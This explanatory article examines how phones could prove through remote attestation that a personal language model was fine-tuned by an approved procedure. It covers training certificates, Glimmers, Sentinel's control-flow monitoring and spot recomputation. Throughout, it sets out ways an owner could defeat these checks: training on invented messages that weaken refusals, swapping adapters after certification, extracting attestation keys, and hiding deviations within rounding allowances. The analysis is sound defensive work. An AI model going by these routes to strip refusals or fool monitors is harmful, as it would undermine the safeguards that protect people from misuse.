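# Remote attestation that a personal model was trained by an approved procedure

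## What an attested training run would prove

In remote attestation, security hardware inside a machine signs a statement about the software running on it, which a distant party can check without access to the machine. A company can use this to keep compromised laptops off its network, and a bank can refuse to transact with a system that fails the check. Those uses concern a machine's state at one moment. A more ambitious use is to attest a process, such as a phone or PC training a language model on its owner's private data. The device's hardware signs evidence of what went into the training and what came out.

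Phones already hold a language model and the owner's messages and emails, which is what personal training needs, but the models do not yet learn from the messages. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, point out that every user receives identical weights, and that the model sees personal material only when software retrieves records and places them in the prompt. In their experiments, an iPhone 17 Pro trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one user's 405 product reviews in 1.74 hours, using about 47% of a battery charge. In a separate test on movie tagging with 100 users, training on the phone raised accuracy from 0.366 to 0.486, close to what a server achieved. Most users gained little, but the eight with 100 or more past records gained 17 points on average, so the benefit is largest for the people with the most private data on the device.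 Song and Tang (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, had already shown that training models with up to 4 billion parameters could fit in less than 1 GB of memory on an older iPhone, though they measured only single training steps there, not whole runs.

The developer of the base model trained it to decline harmful requests, but further training can lower the share it declines, an effect known as refusal loss. The developer can't test the adapted model for this because it has neither the messages nor the new weights, and the owner has good reason to withhold both. Geyko and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct private records from gradients, the corrections that training computes from each example, and the new weights are the accumulated result of such corrections. The developer can instead ask for evidence that the device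 started from the right model, screened the data with an approved filter and trained with approved code.

### The adapter

The new weights usually take the form of an adapter, a small set of added weights that training changes while the base model stays fixed. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

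W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Every later difference between the base and adapted models comes from changes to B and A during training.

An example model has 28 layers and a width of 3,072, with adapters of rank 8 on two square matrices in each layer. Each adapted matrix needs 8 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 49,152 new numbers, compared with 9.4 million in the matrix itself. Together, the adapters have 28 × 2 × 49,152 = 2,752,512 numbers, which fill a file of about 5.5 MB at 16 bits each.

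A file of that size is quick to hash and just as quick to replace. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since one base model can serve many tasks by switching adapters, but it also lets an owner train one adapter and use another. Although the adapter is small, training it requires passing every example forward through the full model and passing the gradients back. In the runs by Geyko and colleagues, the frozen base model therefore took 93% to 96% of the time of each step. Hardware that protects the training has to protect the computation of the entire model, which in those runs peaked at 4.1 GB of memory on the longest examples.

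### One attestation exchange

The protection comes from a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, by Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, defines it as a secure mode of a general-purpose processor that runs alongside the rest of the system but isolated from it. The operating system can start a program in the TEE or deny it resources, but cannot read or alter what the program does.

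Isolation alone doesn't help someone far away, who cannot see which program is running. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what it loads into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. In Intel's SGX, a TEE for single programs, the measurement covers the code and data in the program's memory pages, as well as the pages' relative positions and security flags (Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg, *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*), so changing one instruction changes the measurement.

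The hardware signs the measurement with an attestation key, a secret key that never leaves the device. To show that this key belongs to a real device and not to a script on someone's laptop, the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key, often through one or two intermediate certificates. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's root certificate can follow this chain down to the device. Here the verifier, the party that checks the chain, is the developer or an auditor acting for it. The verifier also keeps a list of approved hashes. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, calls these reference values. Such a list is hard to maintain for a whole phone or PC because it must cover every acceptable version of every component. Niemi and colleagues name the checking of evidence as a major reason the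 industry was slow to adopt attestation of whole devices. A developer that approves only its own training programs has a shorter list to maintain, though each new build adds an entry.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* documents a complete exchange for TDX, the company's TEE for virtual machines. Intel builds TDX into server processors and not into phones, but the sequence would be much the same for a device that trains an adapter:

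1. The developer sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The device loads the training program into the TEE, and the hardware measures it.
3. The program trains the adapter and then requests a report. The hardware fills in the measurement, and the program adds a short field of its own, which has to incorporate the nonce.
4. A small protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks that the report originated on the same machine and signs it. Intel calls the result a quote.
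5. The device sends the quote to the verifier.
6. The verifier follows the certificate chain to Intel's root, checks that the firmware and other trusted components are recent enough, compares the measurement with its approved list, and looks for the expected nonce.
7. The developer acts on the verdict, for instance by granting or refusing the adapted model access to an online service.

Without the nonce, a device could attest honestly once and then resend the same quote for years, which is a replay attack. But Birkholz and colleagues note that a matching nonce proves only that the hardware signed after the verifier chose the number, and that the signed values may be much older. This matters for a training run of several hours, because if the developer sends the nonce at the end, the adapter could date from last month. To know that the run itself is recent, the developer has to send the nonce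 first and approve only code that uses it during training, for example to set the order of the examples. A timestamp often can't replace the nonce, because many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the operating system, which they are supposed to distrust.

### The training certificate

The exchange so far identifies a program. To identify a training run, the program has to put more into its own field of the report. Phala's *Attestation Fields*, a vendor's guide to such reports, gives the size of that field as 64 bytes, which is too small for a list of inputs and outputs but large enough for a hash of one. The training certificate is then a signature of this form:

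certificate = Sign( H( base model, training code, filter, data commitment, adapter, nonce ) )

H is the hash function and Sign is a signature with the attestation key. Each entry except the nonce is a hash or a commitment. The device sends the six entries and the signature, and the developer recomputes H to confirm that the entries match the signed hash. At 32 bytes per entry, the developer receives 192 bytes plus the signature and its certificates, and never sees the dataset or the 5.5 MB adapter.

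The hardware directly measures only one entry, the hash of the training code. The code computes the other hashes and passes them to the hardware, which signs them without checking them. If the code's hash does not match an approved program, the other entries could contain anything, so the verifier has to check that hash before relying on the rest.

The *base model* entry fixes the starting weights. Without it, an owner could start from a copy already stripped of its refusals. The hash must cover the weights in the exact form the device uses. Geyko and colleagues, for example, first merged a shared adapter for the general task into the base model and then compressed the result to 4 bits per weight. A hash of the developer's original release would match neither version.

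The *training code* entry has to cover both the program and its settings: the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the adapter's rank, and any safety constraint such as a limit on how far the weights may move. If the owner can supply a setting at run time, outside the measurement, the owner controls it. How much the hardware measures also varies. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, warn that in an ordinary protected virtual machine the hardware measures only the bootloader, the first code to run, and not the application. They used a variant, confidential containers, in which the measurement includes a policy that lists the hash of every permitted software image.

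The *filter* has its own entry because it may be a classifier with its own weights, which the developer will want to update more often than the training program. The entry identifies which version of the filter screened the records.

The *data commitment* fixes the dataset without revealing it. Guo and colleagues developed their method for federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server, but it also applies to training a personal model. They split the dataset into blocks, hash each block, and combine the hashes in a tree until one root hash remains. During training, the TEE checks each block it reads against the tree, so nobody can commit to one dataset and train on another. In their test, the checks slowed sequential reading by up to 40%, but protecting the whole system reduced training throughput by only about 5% on a small image task, because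 training spends most of its time computing.

They also combine the root with a random number, and this salt is essential for private messages. Suppose an ex-partner has all of a user's messages except one, and suspects that the missing one confirms an appointment at one of 1,000 clinics on some day of the year. An ordinary laptop could hash all 365,000 possible datasets in minutes and see which one matches an unsalted hash. A secret 32-byte salt prevents this because the guesser would also have to find the salt, which is infeasible. The salt also prevents a developer from noticing that two certificates cover the same data. If the training is fully repeatable, someone with a guess about the data could rerun it and compare the resulting adapter's hash, so the program should salt that hash too or keep its random seed secret.

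The *adapter* entry ties the certificate to one file. Without this entry, a genuine certificate could accompany any 5.5 MB file. The developer could not work out the adapter's hash from the other entries without the data, and might not be able to reproduce it even with the data. When Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on the same histories on a phone and on a server, the two versions disagreed on 7.8% of individual predictions because the machines use different kernels and arithmetic.

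Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that replaces trust in the hardware with a mathematical proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one with a similar list of public inputs: a hash of the starting model, a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

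Someone who sees a valid certificate may take it as support for any of these statements:

- The hardware is genuine.
- The code was approved.
- The filter ran on this data.
- This adapter came out.
- This adapter behaves safely.

The manufacturer's certificate chain is evidence that the hardware is genuine. It shows that the signing key belongs to a chip the manufacturer made, provided the key is still secret. It does not show whether someone has since opened the chip or copied the key.

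Code is approved if its hash is on a list, but approved code may still contain mistakes. Geyko and colleagues found that every copy of MLX, Apple's machine learning framework, contained a faulty fast routine for a calculation that training needs at each step. The routine looked up stored weights at the wrong positions and could read and write outside its own memory. It did no harm only because no other part of the program called it. A TEE would have measured this software correctly, and a verifier would have found its hash on the list.

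If the approved code always calls the filter and trains only on what passes, an attested run proves that the filter ran on the data. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that a participant cannot skip any data preparation a training job requires, or change its settings, without changing the attestation. The attestation does not prove that the filter is good or show where the data came from. Guo and colleagues concede that a commitment only prevents a change of dataset partway through and does not stop anyone from supplying bad data. An owner could write 400 fake messages designed to pass the filter and weaken the model's refusals, and the certificate for that run would still be valid in every field.

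The adapter's hash shows which file the run produced, but not which file the phone loads the next morning. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) raises the equivalent question for cloud services, where a customer may approve the protected environment without knowing whether it runs the approved model and adapter.

Attestation gives direct evidence about the hardware, the code, the filtering and the origin of the adapter, but not about the adapter's behaviour. Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg set out three conditions for trusting a program: the relying party can identify it, nothing outside can interfere with it, and there is first-hand evidence of good behaviour or someone trustworthy who vouches for it. A measurement identifies the program and a TEE isolates it. Evidence of good behaviour has to come from elsewhere. The developer can read the training program line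 by line and vouch for it, but how the adapted model answers a harmful request also depends on messages that the developer has not read. The certificate shows that the device followed the approved procedure, and it is evidence of safety only if experiments show that the procedure preserves refusals across the sort of data people actually have.

### The owner as adversary

In personal training, the attacker may be the phone's own user, whereas discussions of TEEs often assume someone or something else, such as a dishonest cloud operator or malware that has taken over the operating system. There are precedents for protecting a device against its user. Niemi and colleagues, in their survey of consumer devices, mention the keys that protect copyrighted films and the identity of a mobile subscriber. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from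 its customers, and they require that the owner be unable to alter the part of the device that produces the evidence or extract its keys.

The protection needed depends on what has gone wrong. The mildest case is an accident, such as a failed update that leaves an old filter in place or an app that loads the wrong version of the base model. Nobody is forging anything, and the owner probably wants to know about the error. Even attestation by ordinary software would catch most of these errors, because the hashes wouldn't match.

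Malware is a real but limited threat. It may control the operating system and try to run an altered training program, which is the attack a TEE is built to withstand. It normally cannot attach probes to the memory chips, and the owner, who also wants it removed, will install a patch or replace the phone. However, malware can still add false records to the message store before training starts, and the certificate would be valid despite the poisoned data.

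An owner who wants a model that refuses less has every power that malware has, along with physical possession, unlimited time and the freedom to choose which device to buy. Such an owner can do much without tampering with the hardware. The owner can invent the data, as above, or obtain a certificate for a harmless adapter and then load a different one. In a relay, the owner presents genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another. The owner can also skip attestation and train a copy of the model on an ordinary computer if its weights are available, so a certificate matters only where something valuable depends on it, such as access to the developer's online services.

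Researchers have also carried out attacks on the hardware itself against several current TEEs. RFC 9334 treats a TEE as moderate protection. Its highest grade is for specialised hardware that withstands an attacker who opens the chip package, disturbs the power supply to cause errors, or reads secrets from fluctuations in power use. A determined owner can try all of these at home, unobserved. Success on a single device may be enough, because whoever extracts its attestation key can use any computer to sign certificates for any number of training runs that never took place, until the verifier learns of the theft and stops accepting that key.

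## Glimmers: checking private contributions inside the user's computer

*Glimmers* (Lie and Maniatis, 2017) proposed a way for a service to check users' private data without seeing it. The check would run inside a TEE on the user's own machine and send the service only a verdict. The proposal was meant for shared services, such as a phone keyboard that learns from everyone who uses it. But as in personal training, the person who might cheat owns the machine, and much of the paper's analysis of the check's limits also applies to a training certificate.

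In the Glimmers example, the keyboard on each device learns a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to type one word after another. The service adds up the weights from all its users, so that when a news story breaks, the keyboard can suggest the names in it to people who have never typed them. Users' sentences stay on their devices, but a high weight between "don't like" and a politician's name reveals a political opinion. Each device therefore blinds its weights by adding a secret random number to each one before sending it.

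### How blinding hides a fraud

The random numbers sum to zero across all the users. Suppose three people report a weight for the same pair of words:

| User | True weight | Blinding value | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −12.5 | −12.4 |
| Carol | 0.5 | −24.7 | −24.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The service sees only the last column. It cannot work out Alice's weight from 38.1 without her blinding value, provided that the blinding values range far more widely than the weights. When it adds up the column, the blinding values cancel and leave the true total of 1.5. They cancel only if every contribution arrives. If Bob's phone is offline, the other two numbers add up to 13.9, which is 12.5 more than the true total of the two remaining weights, 1.4.

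Suppose Alice wants the keyboard to suggest her candidate to everyone, and submits a weight of 538. Her blinded number is 575.2. The service doesn't have her blinding value, so this looks no more suspicious than 38.1. With three users, the total of 538.6 would show that someone had cheated, but not who. With 10,000 users whose honest weights average 0.1, the total rises from about 1,000 to about 1,538 and the average from 0.1 to 0.154, which is a possible result. Alice's submission counts as much as those of 538 people who each sent the maximum. A simple range check would catch her, but it has to run before the blinding, on a machine that she controls.

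### Validation, blinding and signing

Lie and Maniatis considered having a trusted third party, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, do the checking, but expected that to be expensive to deploy. They instead proposed the Glimmer, a small program that runs in an SGX enclave on the user's computer and has components for validation, blinding and signing.

The validation component takes the contribution and any private data needed to check it. For the keyboard, the weight alone may be enough. For a service that pins users' photographs to a map, the component might also need the phone's GPS track, a fingerprint of the camera and the other photos on the device. The enclave discards this data after the check.

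If the contribution is private, the blinding component adds the secret number. A separate trusted service, which could itself be an enclave, generates these numbers and sends one to each user's Glimmer, encrypted so that only that program in a genuine enclave can read it. The signing component then signs what has passed the check. Its key comes from the service, encrypted the same way, so Alice can't sign 575.2 herself.

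The Glimmer may still sign a contribution that fails the check, adding a hidden mark that only the service can read. This stops anyone watching the device from learning the result. But the service can't leave a marked contribution out of the total, for the same reason it can't do without Bob's. The Glimmer could blind a zero in place of the rejected weight, though Lie and Maniatis do not discuss this case.

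### Stronger checks on data from an untrusted source

The range check rejects a weight of 538, but Alice can still invent any weight up to 1. This limits her to the influence of one person instead of 538, which may be enough for the keyboard service, since one exaggerated weight among 10,000 changes the average by less than 0.0001.

To check that the weights reflect real typing, the Glimmer can compare them with key presses and their timings, or with browser logs that contain the typed text. Alice then has to produce a typing history that matches her weights. The Glimmer could also examine a trace of the branches the processor took while running the program that built the weights. Researchers had suggested this method for catching cheats in online games. Alice would then need a plausible trace as well, but she could get a genuine one by running the genuine program on invented typing.

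Each stronger check makes cheating more work but requires a larger Glimmer that handles more private data. None of them shows that the input is authentic, because an SGX enclave cannot read the keyboard, the GPS receiver or the browser's history directly. It has to request this data from the operating system, which Alice can modify to supply whatever she likes. Lie and Maniatis acknowledge that without a protected path from the data's origin, validation can only compare several untrusted sources with one another and with a model of what honest contributions look like.

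In *Using Inputs and Context to Verify User Intentions in Internet Services* (2019), a follow-up from Lie's group, Shuang, Huang and colleagues say more bluntly that without trusted inputs, a Glimmer "can only sanity check" what it receives. They propose adding a trusted hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating system, which records keystrokes, mouse movements and the screen, signs the recordings and passes them to the enclave. It records the screen because typing alone proves little. Not-a-Bot, an earlier system that Lie and Maniatis had cited as a model for checking keyboard activity, only confirms that someone was using the machine around the time of a request, so malware can wait until the user is typing in one program and send a forged request from another.

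The hypervisor cannot easily infer what text the user's actions produce, so Shuang and colleagues prohibit pasting, autocomplete, on-screen keyboards and even the backspace key during recording. These restrictions might be tolerable for authorising a bank payment, their main example, but they would rule out practically every message written on a phone.

Authentic input is much easier to get from a sensor. *SLAPP* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents a working system for the small microcontrollers found in smart-home and factory devices. Protected code on the chip proves that an approved function read the sensor and ran from start to finish, and training can then accept only readings with that proof. An attacker who has taken over the rest of the device's software cannot insert a false temperature. *SLAPP* excludes physical attacks on the hardware, and the proof presumably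 would not reveal that someone had heated the thermometer.

### An adapter trained on invented messages

The earlier case of the owner with 400 fake messages doesn't need blinding, because the weights stay on the phone and nobody adds one person's adapter to another's. Validation and signing still apply. A training certificate already goes further than a trace of the program's branches, since the whole training run takes place inside the TEE. The message store is still the weak point, because the training program reads it through an operating system that the owner may have altered.

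A range check on the trained adapter would offer little protection. Nobody knows the proper range for each of its 2.75 million weights, whereas a word-pair weight should clearly lie between 0 and 1. The training program could cap the size of the adapter's weights to limit how far they can change the model, but an adapter within the cap may still do harm.

The program could instead test the messages for consistency with the phone's contacts, timestamps and typing records, but the owner can edit all of these. Lie and Maniatis suggest relying on outside observers whose records are harder to tamper with. For messages, the natural observer is the provider, which could confirm that one account sent a certain message to another on a certain day. The owner can get past this check by opening a second account and actually sending the messages. At 20 words each and 40 words a minute, typing 400 of them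 takes three hours and twenty minutes. Even a perfect recording of the keyboard would match every word, because the owner really did type them. Shuang and colleagues designed their keyboard recording mainly against malware that acts without the user's knowledge, and a protected keyboard would help with that threat, but it can't establish why someone typed something.

Comparing contributions with typical messages has a different weakness. The developer would reject honest people who write unusual messages and still miss some forgeries. A nurse who discusses overdoses with colleagues, or a novelist writing about a murder, may look more suspicious than a forger who makes the messages ordinary.

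Authenticity is less useful to the developer than it first appears, because genuine messages can also weaken refusals and invented ones can be harmless. The developer needs a signed record that a filter ran, which *VerifiableFL* (2024) creates at run time. The filter must also judge content well, even when someone has written it to get past the filter.

### Convincing the owner and the developer

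The service wants to know that the Glimmer signs only what it has validated, and the user wants to know that nothing private leaves it unblinded. Lie and Maniatis propose that an outside body such as the EFF vet the program on the user's behalf, while the service does its own review. The reviewers then publish the hash of the approved version. The user can have SGX attest that the computer is running this version, and the service seals its signing key to the same hash, so an altered Glimmer could not sign anything.

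They also want formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code has both properties. This is realistic because a Glimmer is small, and they recommend writing it in a simple language such as C, with bounded loops and every secret input marked. A program that trains a language model is much bigger and usually depends on a machine learning framework that its developers did not write. Reviewers could still prove some properties of the small part that reads the messages and writes the certificate.

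Publishing the code lets cheats see what the check looks for. Lie and Maniatis think successful validation depends on keeping some part of the check secret. Their example is a website that tries to distinguish people from bots. Its detection script normally sends back mouse movements and browser details, which can reveal a lot about the user. A Glimmer could examine this data locally and return a single bit, human or bot. To keep the test secret, the website would send it to the enclave as encrypted code after both ends had proved their identity, but then the user's reviewers couldn't read it either.

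The proposed safeguard limits what the Glimmer can send out. The format of its messages is public, and a separate auditing program on the user's side checks that each one contains only one bit, a signature and a response to the website's challenge. Hidden code could still use the bit to leak information, but no faster than one bit per message.

This limit is firm, but it does not always give much protection. A hidden check that ran once a day could send out a 16-digit card number in 54 days, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether the owner has been writing to a union organiser.

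The training certificate described earlier cannot meet such a limit, because its six entries take up 192 bytes. An auditor can see that a message contains one bit, but nobody can tell by inspection whether 32 bytes are a salted hash or an encrypted extract from the owner's mail, so the owner's privacy has to depend on published code. The developer might still keep the filter's weights secret, as long as the published program that applies them has no way to send its decisions out. But that secrecy would become less effective over time, because the owner can test the finished adapter on harmful requests, rewrite the messages and train again until something gets through.

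### Whether anyone built it

Lie and Maniatis called their work a vision paper. They said they were implementing the design, but reported no measurements of its speed or of how often its checks would detect cheating. No implementation or evaluation seems to have followed. Lie's publication list, which runs to 2026, contains none, and the 2019 hypervisor proposal also included no measurements. The list includes vWitness (2023), which uses computer vision to certify a user's interactions with a web page, so it continues the work on trusted input more than the work on the Glimmer.

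In 2017 SGX was available only in processors for client machines, and Intel has since withdrawn it from consumer models. For devices without a suitable TEE, Lie and Maniatis proposed running the Glimmer on another machine, such as a set-top box or a university's computer. The device would check that machine's attestation before sending it any private data.

*CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2021) showed that a check on the user's machine can be fast. It used a TEE there to prove how often the user had performed some action, so that a website could skip the CAPTCHA. Producing and verifying a proof took less than a quarter of a second. But the TEE can keep that count itself, whereas a Glimmer has to check data it gets from elsewhere.

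Progress on that harder problem has been slow across federated learning. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed systems that use either TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs. They found fairly mature methods for proving that a server combined contributions correctly. Checks on the data look feasible, but few systems include them. Proofs of the training itself still take a lot of computation and rarely scale to modern models.

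## Sentinel and spot recomputation: checking training outside the protected environment

Running all of the training inside a TEE avoids the computation needed for a zero-knowledge proof, but it is also often impractical. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier entirely inside a TEE on an Intel server. Training on each 2,048 images took 211 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). The language models in their tests, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, did not fit into the TEE's 16 GB of memory.

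Most TEEs cover the main processor and some of its memory but not the GPU, which does the matrix arithmetic of training much faster. Some recent server GPUs have their own protection, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many widely used GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100 and RTX 4090, have none. On phones, the GPU is usually outside the TEE too, and there is less protected memory. If the training has to run outside the TEE, a program inside can either watch it or repeat parts of it.

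### Watching the training with Sentinel

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Sentinel, a system that monitors the training program while leaving it in ordinary memory. A small recorder runs in TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors. Sentinel is intended for military and other mission-critical devices that train a shared model by federated learning. An attacker who took over one device could send a harmful update to all the others.

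The recorder mainly performs control-flow attestation. A program's control flow is the order in which its parts execute: which function calls which, where each one returns, and which way each branch goes. A log of these jumps reveals whether an attacker exploited a bug to divert the program into other code after it was measured, which an ordinary measurement doesn't reveal. Some earlier schemes reduce this log to a hash. Zhang and colleagues keep the full log because training repeats the same few operations and a server can quickly compare the log with the expected one.

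An attacker can also leave the path alone and change the data, for example by raising the learning rate. Sentinel therefore tracks a set of critical variables as well. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The server sends the device the current weights of the shared model and a fresh challenge, which serves as the nonce.
2. The device loads its training data and settings and makes them read-only.
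3. During training, extra instructions that the developer has built into the program report each call, return and branch to the recorder. They also report what reads or changes the weights, the gradients and the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce.
4. At the end, the TEE signs H(control flow, variables, update, challenge). The device sends the signature, both logs and the update.
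5. The server checks the signature and the challenge. It then compares the control-flow log with the program's expected paths and stops at the first mismatch.
6. The server checks that the settings and data stayed read-only. It also checks that the weights changed only through the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, and that the gradients and loss came from the proper calculations.
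7. The server averages the updates that pass into the shared model and discards the rest.

The signed hash resembles the training certificate, but it covers the update instead of the adapter. For a personal model, the device could send only a hash of the adapter, but the logs might still reveal private information. If the filter takes one branch for messages it accepts and another for those it rejects, the developer can see from the control-flow log which positions in the dataset held rejected messages. A program inside the TEE could avoid this by checking the log there and signing only the verdict.

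### How much Sentinel's results show

Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients over 30 rounds, on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A server and three Raspberry Pi 5 boards, which are cheap single-board computers, simulated the clients. In half the settings, each client had pictures from only half the categories. Honest updates then differ widely, so defences that look for statistical outliers work less well.

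The attacks either diverted the program to a malicious optimizer or replaced the genuine update with a harmful one. In the targeted versions, the attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the shared model misclassify any picture containing a certain mark. The backdoor worked 0% of the time with Sentinel in all eight settings, compared with between 0.1% and 49.5% of the time with FLTrust, the best of the statistical defences against these attacks. Unlike a check on how the training ran, statistical defences need a pool of comparable updates, so they would be hard to apply to a personal adapter, which never joins one.

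On the Raspberry Pi boards, Sentinel increased run time by 8.7% to 20.0% and memory use by less than 1%. The largest log, for 256 pictures, was 119 KB, and checking it took about 6 milliseconds. Log size grew in proportion to the number of pictures, at about 0.46 KB per picture for that model. At the same rate, one pass over the 405 reviews in Geyko and colleagues' phone experiment would produce about 190 KB. Training a large language model would probably produce more log data per example, but log size does not look like the main obstacle.

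The 0% result is limited evidence because both kinds of attack were violations that the recorder looks for. The server discards every update with a bad log, which keeps the backdoor out. Zhang and colleagues also name specially crafted training data as a threat, but none of their four attacks ran the correct program on such data. An owner's invented messages would therefore go undetected, as they would with a Glimmer.

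For the untargeted attacks, which aimed only to make the shared model worse, the paper claims that Sentinel had the highest accuracy, but its own table has several exceptions, all on CIFAR-10. The largest are for Krum, an older statistical defence, which is listed at 88.5% and 84.0% where Sentinel has 67.4% and 65.0%. Those two entries are probably mistakes. No other method exceeded 70% on CIFAR-10 in any test, Krum reached about 50% at best under the targeted attacks, and both numbers are close to Krum's results for the much easier clothing pictures. Even without these entries, other defences beat Sentinel in three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, by up to 1.6 points, so the claim of highest accuracy is wrong. This hardly affects the case for attestation.

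The trusted base is a bigger problem for personal training. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the reporting instructions or the privileged code that controls access to memory, which on a phone is part of the operating system. The recorder learns about the training only from what these two pass to it. The assumption is reasonable for malware that has broken into one app, but an owner who can install a modified operating system could run the approved program to generate a clean log, then give the TEE an adapter from a different program to sign. Zhang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, although they think some might show up as odd execution patterns.

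The experiments were also far smaller than training an adapter for a language model with billions of parameters. The models on the Raspberry Pi boards were two small image networks and an older type of text classifier, and none trained on a GPU. The prototype observes training through the interpreter that runs the training script, so it presumably can't see inside the compiled routines that do the arithmetic. A faulty or altered routine could return the wrong gradient while every call and return appeared in the right order, and only repeating the arithmetic would reveal the error.

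### Repeating a random sample of steps

In spot recomputation, the TEE repeats a few randomly chosen steps and compares the results with those of the unprotected processor. Jin and colleagues trace the general idea to work in 1999 on auditing programs that run on other people's computers. TrustFL, from the 2020 INFOCOM networking conference, was an early version for federated learning. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), each participant in TrustFL trained on a GPU and committed to the results with a tree of hashes, and a TEE then verified the results. This was 10 to 100 times faster than training in the TEE.

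Ge and colleagues apply the method to differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. Because the noise makes the model less accurate, a company that has promised to add it has a motive to cheat, much as an owner might want to leave out a safety constraint.

In their design, the TEE and the GPU start with the same weights and the same order of examples. At each step:

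1. The GPU computes the gradients for a batch of examples, caps and averages them, and sends the average to the TEE.
2. The TEE checks that the average is within the cap, which is cheap enough to do every time.
3. The TEE makes a secret random choice, with probability p, of whether to check this step in full. If so, it recomputes the average from the same examples and compares the two.
4. The TEE releases the random seed for the noise, and both sides apply the same update.

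The steps to check must be chosen after the GPU has sent its answer. Otherwise a cheater could compute those steps correctly and alter only the others.

The TEE applies every update itself, so it always has a trusted copy of the trained weights and can check step 900 without repeating the 899 steps before it. For an adapter, this copy is small. The 2.75 million weights in the earlier example would take up about 33 MB at 32 bits per number, including the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. But recomputing a step still requires the entire base model.

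The chance of catching a cheat follows from the random choice. An altered step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, m altered steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

| Altered steps (m) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

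The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so fifty altered steps are as likely to escape detection in a run of 10,000 steps as in a run of 100.

Ge and colleagues tested the design on one GPU and a protected virtual machine with 64 CPUs, training LoRA adapters for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two older and much smaller language models. With p = 0.1, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than without checks. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long, based on a few timed steps. For example, one pass over a text-generation dataset with the medium-sized GPT-2 took 302 seconds without checks and 315 seconds with them, compared with an estimated 2,549 seconds in the TEE.

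The overhead is low partly because the checks run in the background while the GPU continues training. The TEE withholds the certificate until every check has finished. The checks need a lot of spare processing power. For the smaller RoBERTa model on one task, each check took 166 core-seconds, so the 143 checks in an eleven-minute pass used about 6.6 core-hours. Eight phone cores of the same speed would need about 50 minutes for the checks alone.

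### When honest processors disagree

The comparison in step 3 can't require identical numbers, because processors round. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU and a main processor add up millions of products in different orders, so their gradients differ slightly even when both follow the procedure exactly.

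A cheat can exploit any allowance made for differences between honest runs. Ge and colleagues found that these differences were tiny on most steps but occasionally about ten times larger. A tight limit would stop honest runs at those rare steps, while a loose one would let a cheat push the model slightly in the wrong direction at every step.

The TEE adds up the small differences it finds between the GPU's results and its own, and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If a single difference is too large, the TEE recomputes that step at 64-bit precision and accepts it if the GPU's result is close enough to this more exact one. It allows only a fixed number of these exceptions per run.

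These rules limit the total undetected deviation to 5.5 times the cap on a single gradient for RoBERTa and 9.5 times for GPT-2, with a 5% chance that a cheat exceeds the limit without being caught. In the paper's tests, a deviation equal to that cap had about the same effect as one fully altered step. With p = 0.1, a cheat who needs the effect of 40 altered steps and can hide 10 of them in the rounding has a 95.8% chance of being caught, compared with 98.5% if none could be hidden.

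These limits apply to one combination of GPU and TEE, and a different GPU family needs new ones. This is manageable in a data centre, but a developer of personal models would have to calibrate limits for many phone chips, and perhaps repeat some of the work after software updates. Ge and colleagues tested their settings on only one run not used in the calibration, which passed comfortably.

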